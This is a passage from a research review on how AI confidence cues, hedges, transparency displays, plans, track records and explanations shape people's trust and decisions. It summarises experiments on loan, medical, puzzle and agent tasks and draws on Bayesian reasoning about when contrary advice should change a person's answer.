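Overall accuracy was 63.9% with unhedged AI and 72.8% with first-person hedges. With general hedges it was 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement over unhedged AI.

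Random first-person hedges seem to have helped people by reminding them to check the AI's answers. A hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8 when the AI was wrong. Agreeing with the AI less often would not explain this net gain, because when an AI is right half the time, people who simply do that lose as many right answers as they gain. People must have got better information from somewhere, and they reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

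Part of the benefit appeared even on answers without a hedge. When those answers were wrong, people in the first-person group were still right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw hedges. Seeing occasional hedges may have made the first-person group warier of all the AI's answers. These breakdowns are exploratory and come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough. Poelitz and colleagues say the experiment showed no gain in accuracy, which fits the comparison of hedged with unhedged answers but not the nine-point difference between the groups.

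The two styles may have different effects because people interpret them differently. Of the people who saw first-person hedges, 21% attributed the uncertainty to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw general hedges. People who saw general hedges more often thought that the question was hard or that the sources disagreed, which gave them less reason to think they could do better themselves. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. People with no AI still did best, at 74.2%, so the hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment mostly undid harm that a poor system had caused.

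Hedges should help more if they appear on wrong answers. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle task and asked whether the AI had picked the right piece, which they could not see. With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones (AUC of 0.50). When the researchers added a precise description of the piece, and a hedge on moves they knew to be wrong, people accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

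No real system can identify which of its moves are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues placed the hedges according to the model's own reported uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at flagging errors in their experiment, people took the hedges seriously but did not make better decisions. The researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Even random hedges helped in Kim's experiment, but participants there could search for the answer, which Poelitz's participants could not do.

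### One score or many

A long answer may be reliable in some parts and unreliable in others, and a single uncertainty score doesn't show which parts are which. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail in displaying uncertainty. In their study, 192 American graduates answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A second saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score (the "relation" level). A third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

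| Display | Agreed with AI | Correct | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Relation | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, whereas a warning should make them agree less. Agreement rose by about 6 points when the AI was right and by 6 or 11 points when it was wrong, depending on which of the paper's two sets of estimates one uses. The shading was based on token probabilities, so much of an answer could have looked safe even if its conclusion was wrong.

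A different side effect of the relation display was that people checked answers less often. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions, down from 56% without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. If so, people were wrong to rely on it, because it did not make them more accurate. They may have taken the diagram as a sign that someone had already checked the answer. The diagram also differed from the other displays in layout and content, so its level of detail may not explain the effect.

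### Percentages, labels and phrases

The form of a cue seems to matter less than designers might expect. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American chatbot users each saw one exchange about a physics problem, snake plant care or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a label in a speech bubble, a list of sources, sources with confident or doubtful wording, or no cue. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

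Answers with a high-confidence cue scored 3.77 and those with a low-confidence cue 3.62. That is a very small difference, given that the cues, taken literally, mark one answer as likely to be right and the other as unlikely. People trusted the chatbot slightly more when it showed its confidence as a label rather than a percentage. All the differences between displays disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, but by then they no longer needed a confidence cue. The experiment measured impressions of a single answer, so it can't show whether any cue would improve decisions.

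The response may be weak partly because people disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated 85% would mislead anyone who reads it as "verified". Several users switched between meanings during the interview.

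The interviewees also wanted to know what the score was based on. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes work on explaining in words where a fact-checking model's uncertainty comes from. For the loan officer, "70% confident" could become "the tax return and the bank statements show different incomes for the baker". The score only gives him a reason to be careful, but with the explanation he also knows which two documents to open and can judge whether he is better placed than the system to resolve the conflict.

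In experiments on lending, the confidence score often predicts people's decisions better than the explanation does. When Cau and Spano gave 288 people eight loan applications, high AI confidence made them rely on the AI more and reduced their mental effort. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025) reanalysed data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications. When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision (odds ratio 2.83). For people who saw a general description of how the model worked, this means accuracy rose from about 49% to 73%. Feature-based explanations had a smaller effect (odds ratio 1.46).

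These results don't show that the score helped people tell good advice from bad. The analysis of confidence covered only cases where the AI was right, and in those cases deciding correctly is the same as following the AI's advice. The applications on which the AI was confident were probably also easier, so people might have judged them better even without a score.

Cau and Spano separately analyzed 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and showed low confidence. Among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, 11% copied the AI's mistake when they saw a feature-based explanation, compared with 28% who saw the general description. Among people who do enjoy it, about 24% copied the mistake with the feature-based explanation and 17% with the general description. This reversal is only just statistically significant and rests on few decisions, so it needs to be replicated before designers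 rely on it.

### When an inaccurate score teaches better

The work described so far aims to improve decisions made while the AI is present. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment on whether an AI's confidence scores can also teach people to judge their own certainty. 300 American novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images, learning the right answer after each, then another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each, and finally 180 with no help.

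All participants saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw only the predicted label, "blast" or "non-blast". Another saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had been trained on people's probability judgements. The third group saw probabilities that the experimenters had recalibrated to match the classifier's accuracy. Most of the recalibrated probabilities were below 10% or above 90%.

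| Display | Calibration error of the display | People's calibration error, before and after | People's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | – | 0.067, little change | 67%, 70% |
| Original, cautious scores | 0.036 | 0.063, 0.041 | 70%, 74% |
| Recalibrated scores | 0.005 | 0.062, little change | 69%, 72% |

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between stated probability and actual frequency. A fall from 0.063 to 0.041 corresponds to a gap shrinking from 25 to 20 percentage points. Only the people who saw the badly calibrated scores became better calibrated.

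To see what they had learned, the experimenters fitted a curve that relates stated probabilities to actual frequencies:

log-odds of the actual frequency = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0, and an α below 1 means a person's estimates are too extreme. In the group with cautious scores, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55, but it hardly changed in the other groups. If we ignore β, which was small, cells that the cautious-score group rated 95% likely to be blasts were blasts about 70% of the time at first and 83% afterwards.

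They could have achieved this by learning which cells were hard to classify, or by making all their estimates less certain. The evidence favours the second explanation, that they picked up the AI's general level of certainty without learning when to be more or less certain. Their accuracy did not improve significantly more than that of the other groups. The experimenters also applied a correction that cancels any uniform change in certainty. After it, all three groups' estimates had become slightly more informative, by about the same amount.

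This explains why the novices did not learn from the accurate scores. Those scores suited a classifier that was wrong on 6% of images, but the novices were wrong on about 30%. Nearly half of the novices' estimates were already below 10% or above 90%, so equally extreme scores from the AI gave them no reason to change. The cautious scores were closer to the certainty that the novices' own accuracy justified. By the same reasoning, cautious scores would probably worsen the estimates of an expert who was already too cautious.

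If the novices picked up only the general level of certainty, they may not have needed an AI to learn it. A message such as "you are usually 90% sure and right 70% of the time" might have worked just as well, but no group received one. The experiment also tested people in a single session, so the effect may not last.

Despite this result, displayed confidence should still be accurate, at least while people are using the AI to decide. Suppose a novice who is right 70% of the time sees a cautious score of 65% for an AI verdict that is 95% likely to be right. If he takes the score at face value, he will trust his own judgement over the AI's, and when the two differ he will usually be wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious scores may be preferable in chatbots because people lose more trust after a confident mistake than after a hesitant right answer. But cautious scores would do the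 same harm there whenever they led someone to reject good advice.

The best confidence score to show when teaching depends on the learner as well as on the AI. The experimenters want any score adjusted for teaching to be clearly labeled and the calibrated probability to stay available, because they don't think this dependence justifies secretly misreporting a model's confidence. Their participants knew that the classifier was about 94% accurate and still became more cautious after seeing its scores. They might have learned less if the scores had been labeled as deliberately too low.

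## Showing what the system is doing and where it is weak

A confidence cue describes one recommendation, while displayed state covers the system's current activity, plan, track record and known limits.

### Three levels of transparency

Much of the research on displayed state involves robots and drones, where an operator has to know when to step in. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed situation awareness-based agent transparency, a model that is now widely used. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person notices what is happening, understands it and anticipates what will happen next. The model has three levels, each supporting one of these steps.

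| Level | What the display shows | Example for the baker's file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current goals, actions and plans | Comparing the tax return with the bank statements |
| 2 | The reasoning behind them, including constraints | The documents show different incomes, and the bank's rules require a single figure |
| 3 | Expected outcomes and their uncertainty | Estimated risk between 15% and 25%, depending on which income is right |

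In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, people chose between two plans that a software agent proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. When the display included more levels of transparency, people more often accepted the agent's preferred plan when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. They also trusted the agent more, and their workload did not measurably increase. Reviews of this research, such as a 2022 review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, have generally found that transparency improves operators' performance and awareness without adding to their mental workload. Trust rose in some experiments and not in others.

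These results are better than those for most explanations of single predictions, probably because the displays showed facts directly relevant to choosing between plans. Experiments usually add each level to the previous ones, so it is hard to know whether a particular level helped or people just benefited from having more information.

### Current activity

Many chatbots show a short "thinking" message before they answer. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, asked 234 Americans to describe a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. A chatbot then gave advice on each. One group saw only the advice. The other two first saw a five-second panel that described the chatbot's aims, stressing empathy in one group and expert knowledge in the other. The researchers used the same prompt to generate the advice in every group.

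On a 100-point scale of "understanding and trust", the chatbot scored 71.6 with the expertise panel and 61.7 with no panel. It scored 65.4 with the empathy panel, which was not significantly different from either of the other scores. Only one of the scale's four statements mentions trust, and the other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of the chatbot's competence did not differ significantly between groups.

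In their comments, many participants treated the thinking time as a sign of effort. One wrote that the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". This inference is sensible with people, since a colleague who spends an hour on a file has usually checked more than one who spends a minute. But the panel stayed up for five seconds whatever the problem, and its text came from a separate request for a statement of values, so it could raise trust without indicating whether the advice was good. Even real thinking time is ambiguous, because a model may take longest on the questions that are hardest for it and that it most often gets wrong.

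The group without a panel also had no five-second wait, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the words. The display made the system seem to be working hard, so some participants expected more from the advice and were disappointed when it turned out to be basic.

Showing people what the system is actually doing gives them a chance to step in before it finishes. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use AI agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the running trace hard to follow. One user without a technical background could not evaluate it at all and said, "I basically trust it."

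Pu and colleagues then built a side panel that picks out decisions the agent made without instructions from the user. Sixteen people tried it while an agent built a web application or generated a video for them. The panel helped them notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. It also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. For the loan officer, a line such as "treated December's sales as typical" would be more useful than the full trace, because he may know that bakeries sell more at Christmas.

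Simple status signals take less attention to read. In *The Signal Rail*, Grella (2026) argues that the moving symbols in current command-line tools show little more than that the program is running, so a stalled network connection can look the same as thinking. He proposes a single row of characters with a different pattern for each of twelve states, which should let users see whether the agent is working, is waiting for them, is waiting for something else, or has failed. The patterns differ in position and movement as well as colour, and each has a text label.

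Grella also sets rules against misleading signals. The display may show a percentage only if the system can measure its progress, and it must stay still when nothing is happening. When he built the display into a voice assistant, he left out the warning state because the assistant had no real source of warnings. These rules would forbid a five-second thinking panel that appears regardless of what the system is doing.

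Grella has not yet tested whether users can read the patterns, and in earlier studies he cites, people had trouble reading light signals. In a study of 1,006 smart-speaker users, people correctly identified only about 37% of the light signals tested. In another, designers tried to convey eleven states with a single blinking light, but people could distinguish only five categories. The labels and positions in Grella's display may help, but users will probably have to learn the patterns.

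A readable status signal can reveal some failures, though it rarely shows whether advice is right. For example, a loan officer who sees that the credit check failed knows that the recommendation is based on an incomplete file.

### Plans

A plan lets the user look for mistakes before the system acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent to carry out six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in use today. It wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome.

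The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor correct the actions.

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Outcome correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
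| Change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so seeing the plan did not help them tell the two apart. The currency plan shows why. It put the two transactions the user wanted in the same step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. The plan looked complete to anyone who had forgotten that rule from the tutorial.

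He and colleagues count trust as calibrated if people trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. By this measure, trust was calibrated about half the time in all four groups. The measure is a little unfair because it scores people on the plan, when they were asked about the outcome. The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent usually then chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People still did badly when judged by outcomes, since they trusted the currency plan nearly as much as the alarm plan.

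Letting people edit the plans made no significant difference to outcomes overall, and it increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to about 11%, but they also damaged correct plans. On the alarm task, the success rate fell from about 92% to 78%. With better agents, more plans will be correct, so unnecessary edits could become the larger risk.

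In the Japan trip task, having users approve each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Users could compare a specific itinerary with the request, which is easier than predicting how an agent will carry out a plan. But people who approved each action were no better than the others at judging whether the final result was correct.

### Track record

People deciding how far to trust a system may have several figures to weigh, including its past results. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) compared three such figures in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. They asked 1,224 American online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants gave an initial answer, saw a model's prediction with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer.

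The researchers told participants that the model had been right on either 60% or 90% of a large earlier data set (its stated accuracy). The confidence scores were either mostly modest (50% to 80%) or high (80% to 100%). After making 20 predictions, participants learned the model's observed accuracy on those cases, either 55% or 95%, and then made 20 more.

Before people knew the model's observed accuracy, high confidence scores made them think its predictions were more likely to be right, but did not reliably make them follow it more often. A higher stated accuracy did increase how often they followed the model and how much they said they trusted it. In the groups with the less accurate model, however, the two effects on behaviour were similar in size. High confidence increased switching to the model's answer by 0.15 standard deviations and high stated accuracy increased it by 0.17, though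 only the second increase was clearly different from zero.

Once people knew the observed accuracy, it had a larger effect than confidence on how often they followed the model and how much they reported trusting it. But everyone saw the same 20 predictions in the second round, 16 of them correct, so the track record changed how often people followed equally good advice. Participants working alone were right on about 63% of these cases, so those who rejected the model's advice because of its poor record would usually have done worse as a result.

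Even 20 cases can be informative, though Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may have relied too heavily on so short a record. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20 cases. People who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it get 55% right had good reason to think that the earlier data set differed from the cases in front of them. They could not have known that the researchers had picked the cases to produce that record.

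He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand. But better understanding did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or get better results.

### Known limits

In an experiment on skin cancer detection, telling people about an AI system's weaknesses did not lower their trust in it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in Britain an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the AI's training data. Participants rated their trust in each assessment from 0 to 100.

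Before they started, one group received only basic information about the AI. Three other groups also saw examples of its assessments. One saw examples in which the AI was confident, one saw examples in which it was unconfident, and one saw both. The last group saw both kinds of example and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's assessment.

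The group that saw this weakness trusted the assessments more than the group with basic information, by 73 points to 67, and thought the AI was more accurate. People may have taken the extra detail as a sign that the developers understood their system. But seeing the weakness may have contributed little to the increase, because the group that saw both kinds of example without the demonstration averaged 71, which was not significantly different from 73. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that the demonstration raised trust, and no evidence that it made people more cautious.

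Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of lesions, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The researchers measured calibration as the gap between a person's ratings and the AI's performance. For the case-by-case trust ratings, the set of lesions accounted for about 31% of the variation in this gap, and the introduction for another 3%.

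Much of that difference comes from how the measure is calculated. If the AI is right on 12 lesions in one set and 8 in another, two people who see different sets but give it identical ratings will have different gaps. In the ratings themselves, the set of lesions accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally. The researchers also found no sign that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which assessments were right.

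### Telling right advice from wrong

One test of a display is whether it would look different if the recommendation were wrong. The five-second thinking panel and a figure for overall accuracy would both look the same. So would a general warning about blurred images, but a user could apply it by checking whether the image in front of them was blurred. Similarly, a track record broken down by type of applicant gives the officer a reason to treat the baker's file differently from a salaried applicant's.

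A fixed accuracy figure can still affect which advice people reject. If the officer learns that the system is right 95% of the time, he may override it only on the files where he is most certain. This could explain why, in the fake-review experiment, people who saw the AI's overall accuracy lost less from misjudging which advice to follow than people who saw heatmaps.

Direct evidence about the case can do much more, as Poelitz and colleagues found in their puzzle experiment. Participants knew the pattern the AI was supposed to build. One group could also see the AI's board, and another read a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen.

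| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| AI's usual message | 79% | 78% |
| Usual message and description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Usual message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

All three groups thought the AI sounded about equally confident. The board and the description helped because people could compare the AI's choice with the pattern they had in mind.

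The board also made people accept fewer right moves. Only 36% of the AI's moves in this experiment were right, so the board clearly helped overall. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right more than about 77% of the time, they would make fewer correct decisions with the board than with the usual message alone. The description would remain useful until the AI was right about 98% of the time. These figures count every refusal of a right move as a mistake, although people could also ask the AI to explain or check its move, which might take only a few seconds.

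The loan officer could make the same kind of comparison if the screen showed the figures the system had taken from the baker's documents. If the system had misread the $41,000 income on her tax return as $14,000, he could find the mistake without knowing how the system estimates risk.

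## How preferred conclusions shape the reading of explanations

A loan officer who earns a bonus on every loan he signs reads that the baker's debts added 8 points to her risk and that her nine years in business took off 3. He may look for faults in the first figure and accept the second without checking it. An officer with no bonus might do the same because he knows the bakery trade and has good reason to doubt the first figure. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how far advice should change the mind of someone who only wants to be right.

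### When it is rational to keep one's answer

Suppose a person is 80% sure that the answer is A rather than B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says B. In 100 situations like this, A would be the answer in 80, and the adviser would wrongly say B in 24 of them. B would be the answer in the other 20, and the adviser would rightly say B in 14. The adviser therefore says B 38 times, and A is still the answer in 24 of those cases, or 63%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a person should hold after new evidence:

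P(A, given advice B) = (0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

Suppose a person choosing between two answers, A and B, favors A, and an adviser they believe is right 70% of the time recommends B. If the person was more than 70% sure of A, they should become less sure but still answer A. If they were 60% sure, their confidence in A should fall to 39%, and they should switch to B. With two possible answers, contrary advice should change a person's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the person's confidence. An experimenter who finds that most people reject contrary advice therefore can't call them biased without knowing how sure they were and how accurate they thought the adviser was.

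It can also be rational to trust an adviser less for disagreeing. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or a guesser who is right 50% of the time, so the average accuracy is again 70%. If a person is 80% sure that the answer is A rather than B, their estimate of the chance that the adviser is an expert should fall from 50% to 34% if the adviser says B, and rise to 60% if the adviser says A.

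These calculations assume that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the person's own. But the officer and the system read the same tax return, and an error in it could mislead both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes a study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which professional radiologists ignored this overlap. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and on average the AI did not improve their performance.

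### What would show a motive

To show that people's preferences affect how they read explanations, an experimenter has to change what they want to be true while keeping the evidence the same. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes how psychologists usually manipulate motivation. To encourage accuracy, they ask people to consider the information even-handedly or warn them that they will have to justify their opinions. To encourage a preferred conclusion, they often mention who supports it, such as party leaders or scientific experts. Mentioning supporters is a weak test of motive, because an expert's support is also evidence. Assigning the officers' bonus by lottery avoids this problem.

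To learn whether explanations restrain motivated reasoning, the experimenter would also have to vary whether officers see them. Suppose officers who see only recommendations approve 60% of a set of files with the bonus and 50% without it. Wanting to approve then raises the rate by 10 percentage points. If explanations shrink this gap to 4 points, they restrain motivated reasoning. If the gap grows to 15 points, officers are using the explanations to justify the conclusion they wanted. The experimenter would need to check that officers with the bonus don't skip the explanations. A change in the overall approval rate would not answer the question, because explanations could make all officers more cautious, whatever they wanted.

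Another approach is to find people whose hopes and expectations differ, such as a patient who hopes a mole is harmless but thinks it probably isn't. If he gives more weight to the reasons for "harmless" than to the reasons for "dangerous", his hope is the more likely cause. If he does the opposite, he is favouring what he already believed.

### Explanations that match existing beliefs

Bauer and colleagues studied how explanations change beliefs as well as decisions. In their first experiment, 607 members of the public played an investment game. In each round, a player had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. The player could keep the 10 units, or invest them and end the round with 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

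Players judged ten borrowers without help, then 20 with an AI's predictions, then the first ten again without help. One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw LIME explanations, which used coloured bars to show how much each trait had affected the prediction. Nobody learned during the game whether their decisions had been right.

At first, players gave the most weight to agreeableness, which the AI hardly used. Seeing explanations cut that weight by 45% and raised the weights on the two traits that most affected the AI's predictions, patience by 95% and competitiveness by 240%. Patience counted in a person's favor and competitiveness counted against them. When players went back to judging alone, the effects on patience (59%) and competitiveness (149%) partly remained, but agreeableness returned to about its old weight. Predictions without explanations had no lasting effect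 on the weights.

| Stage | Correct decisions, predictions only | Correct decisions, predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With the AI | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Alone, after | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The explanations made decisions worse because they strengthened a suspicion that players already had. Even before they saw the AI's prediction, players invested less often with the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, players with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players without them. Players with explanations were right in 53.5% of these cases and players without them in 78.9%. These figures almost exactly match how often each group followed the AI, so overruling it was almost always a mistake. Players seem to have counted competitiveness against the borrower a second time,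 after the AI had already done so in its prediction.

Bauer and colleagues interpret the lasting changes as confirmation bias, with players keeping the two lessons that fitted their beliefs and dropping the one about agreeableness, which didn't. A simpler possibility is that players remembered the effects shown as long bars and forgot the one shown as a short bar. The two traits that confirmed players' beliefs had the largest effects on the AI's predictions, while agreeableness had almost none.

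The second experiment measured beliefs directly. In it, 153 people who worked in the German property business priced apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne that differed only in city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district. The experts first stated how many euros per square metre each feature added or subtracted. They then priced eight apartments with no AI, with an AI's price, or with an AI's price and a SHAP explanation of it. Finally, they stated the value of each feature again.

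The experts changed these values by an average of €166 without AI and €165 with the AI's price alone, but by €299 with explanations. Bauer and colleagues then estimated how far the explanations moved the experts' beliefs towards the values they displayed. They counted an explanation as confirming if it matched the expert's view on whether a feature raised or lowered the price, which it did about half the time. The table shows how much an expert's final value changed for every €100 that the explanation assigned to a feature.

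| Confidence in the first belief | Explanation conflicted | Explanation confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| All experts' beliefs | €30 | €47 |
| Low confidence | €34 | €45 |
| High confidence | €15 | €45 |

Explanations that confirmed experts' beliefs had about 50% more influence overall than those that did not. The gap was larger for beliefs the experts held with high confidence, and it was not statistically significant for other beliefs.

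According to Bauer and colleagues, someone who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with them, but this is true only if they already know how reliable the explanation is. If they don't, a sign that contradicts a confident belief is a reason to doubt the source, as with the adviser who might be an expert or a guesser. The doubt should be stronger when the belief is more confident, which matches the pattern in the table. The experts may still have been too stubborn, but the experiment doesn't show that they were.

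The experiment also does not show a motive, since no expert stood to gain if balconies turned out to be valuable. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people enjoy learning they were right and may follow a system partly for that reason. This would be a directional goal, but they did not vary it.

### Beliefs carried into other decisions

The same experts then priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. They had no AI for this task.

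| Earlier help | Few Green voters in the district | Many Green voters in the district |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| AI's price | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| AI's price and explanation | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Among experts who had seen explanations, estimated prices were about €2,950 per square metre higher in districts with many Green voters than in districts with fewer. In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, the difference was about €1,265. The experts had apparently learned that Green districts are expensive and applied the rule more strongly in a city where nobody had shown that it held. Their prices were not measurably less accurate than the other groups'. Each expert priced only one apartment, so every figure in the table is based on a few dozen people at most, and the effect in districts with many Green voters is only marginally significant.

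Readers can learn a general rule from a list of feature effects, even though the list describes only how the model treated one case. A loan officer who repeatedly reads "two missed payments, +6 points" may start to give missed payments more weight when judging applicants for a different kind of loan.

Bauer and colleagues worry that what people learn from explanations will make coworkers' judgments diverge. Suppose some recruiters already think women are less productive, and an explanation occasionally lists "female" as a negative factor. Those recruiters may become surer of their view while the others ignore the explanation, so an applicant's chances would depend more on who reads the file. The experiments did not test this prediction, but it follows if explanations have more influence when they confirm what people already believe.

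### Familiar reasons at job centres

In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) looked for a similar effect at a European public employment agency. When someone registered as unemployed, a counsellor saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk of long-term unemployment (low, medium or high), kept or changed it, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most important, while those at three other centres did not. About 45,000 people registered at the six centres during the experiment.

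Wan and colleagues inferred counsellors' beliefs instead of asking about them, using the seven features (such as age and receipt of a social subsidy) that best predicted counsellors' final assessments. They counted how many of these seven were among the six features in each explanation. The software recorded an explanation's features even when counsellors could not see them. The table gives the average confidence implied by their estimates.

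| | No features in common | Four or more in common |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation hidden | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Explanation shown | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that counsellors were more confident when an explanation matched their own view of what matters than when it didn't. Most of the 0.28-point difference seems to come from unfamiliar reasons unsettling counsellors rather than familiar ones reassuring them. When the explanation contained familiar reasons, counsellors who saw it were only 0.03 points more confident than those who didn't. When it contained no familiar reasons, they were 0.25 points less confident. That drop may be healthy if it leads counsellors to take a second look.

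The effect also shrinks quickly when the comparison is less extreme, to 0.03 points between explanations with at least four features in common and those with two or fewer.

The statistical tests treat each assessment as independent, although the researchers assigned explanations to whole job centres. There are only 20 ways to divide six centres into two groups of three, so a test based on the actual assignment could not give a one-sided p-value below 5%. Wan and colleagues reply that the effect grew with the overlap, which ordinary differences between centres would not easily produce. This strengthens the case for an effect, but the counsellors' beliefs are also uncertain, because the researchers inferred them from assessments the counsellors made after seeing the algorithm's.

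Wan and colleagues call the extra confidence unwarranted. It could be partly justified, since an experienced counsellor has some reason to trust a system that relies on the features she has found important. The experiment did not measure whether the counsellors made worse decisions, and it gave them no reason to prefer one assessment over another.

### Beliefs that distort tests of explanations

Existing beliefs can also make an explanation look more useful than it is. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) studies belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable. People can show this bias even when they don't care about the conclusion. For example, they more often reject the valid argument "all birds are animals, no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" than the same argument about cats.

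A common test of explanations asks people to predict a model's answer, on the assumption that they must understand the model to do so. But when a model is usually right, people can pass the test by working out the right answer themselves. González and colleagues therefore compared a good reading-comprehension model with one they had trained to follow a silly rule, which was to answer with the first occurrence in the text of the question's last word. They asked 123 online workers to predict the models' answers, with or without highlights produced by one of two methods.

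| What people saw | Predicted the good model's answer | Predicted the silly model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45% | 16% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |
| Simple gradients | 79% | 69% |

Without explanations, people predicted that the silly model would give the correct answer in 48% of cases, three times as often as they predicted its actual answer, even though they saw that answer after every question. Either kind of highlight made their predictions much more accurate. Which method looked better depended on the model, so a test with only the good model would have favoured integrated gradients.

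These results also show that people can give up an expectation when an explanation contradicts it. The task made this easy because the highlights often marked the words the model would choose and because nobody was attached to the expected answer.

### Agreement and contradiction

In a self-diagnosis experiment reported in *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people read eight short descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses for each and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. An AI with a synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis and explained in two or three sentences how it fitted the symptoms. The researchers had scripted the advice so that it matched each person's choice in four cases and differed from it in the other four.

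| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
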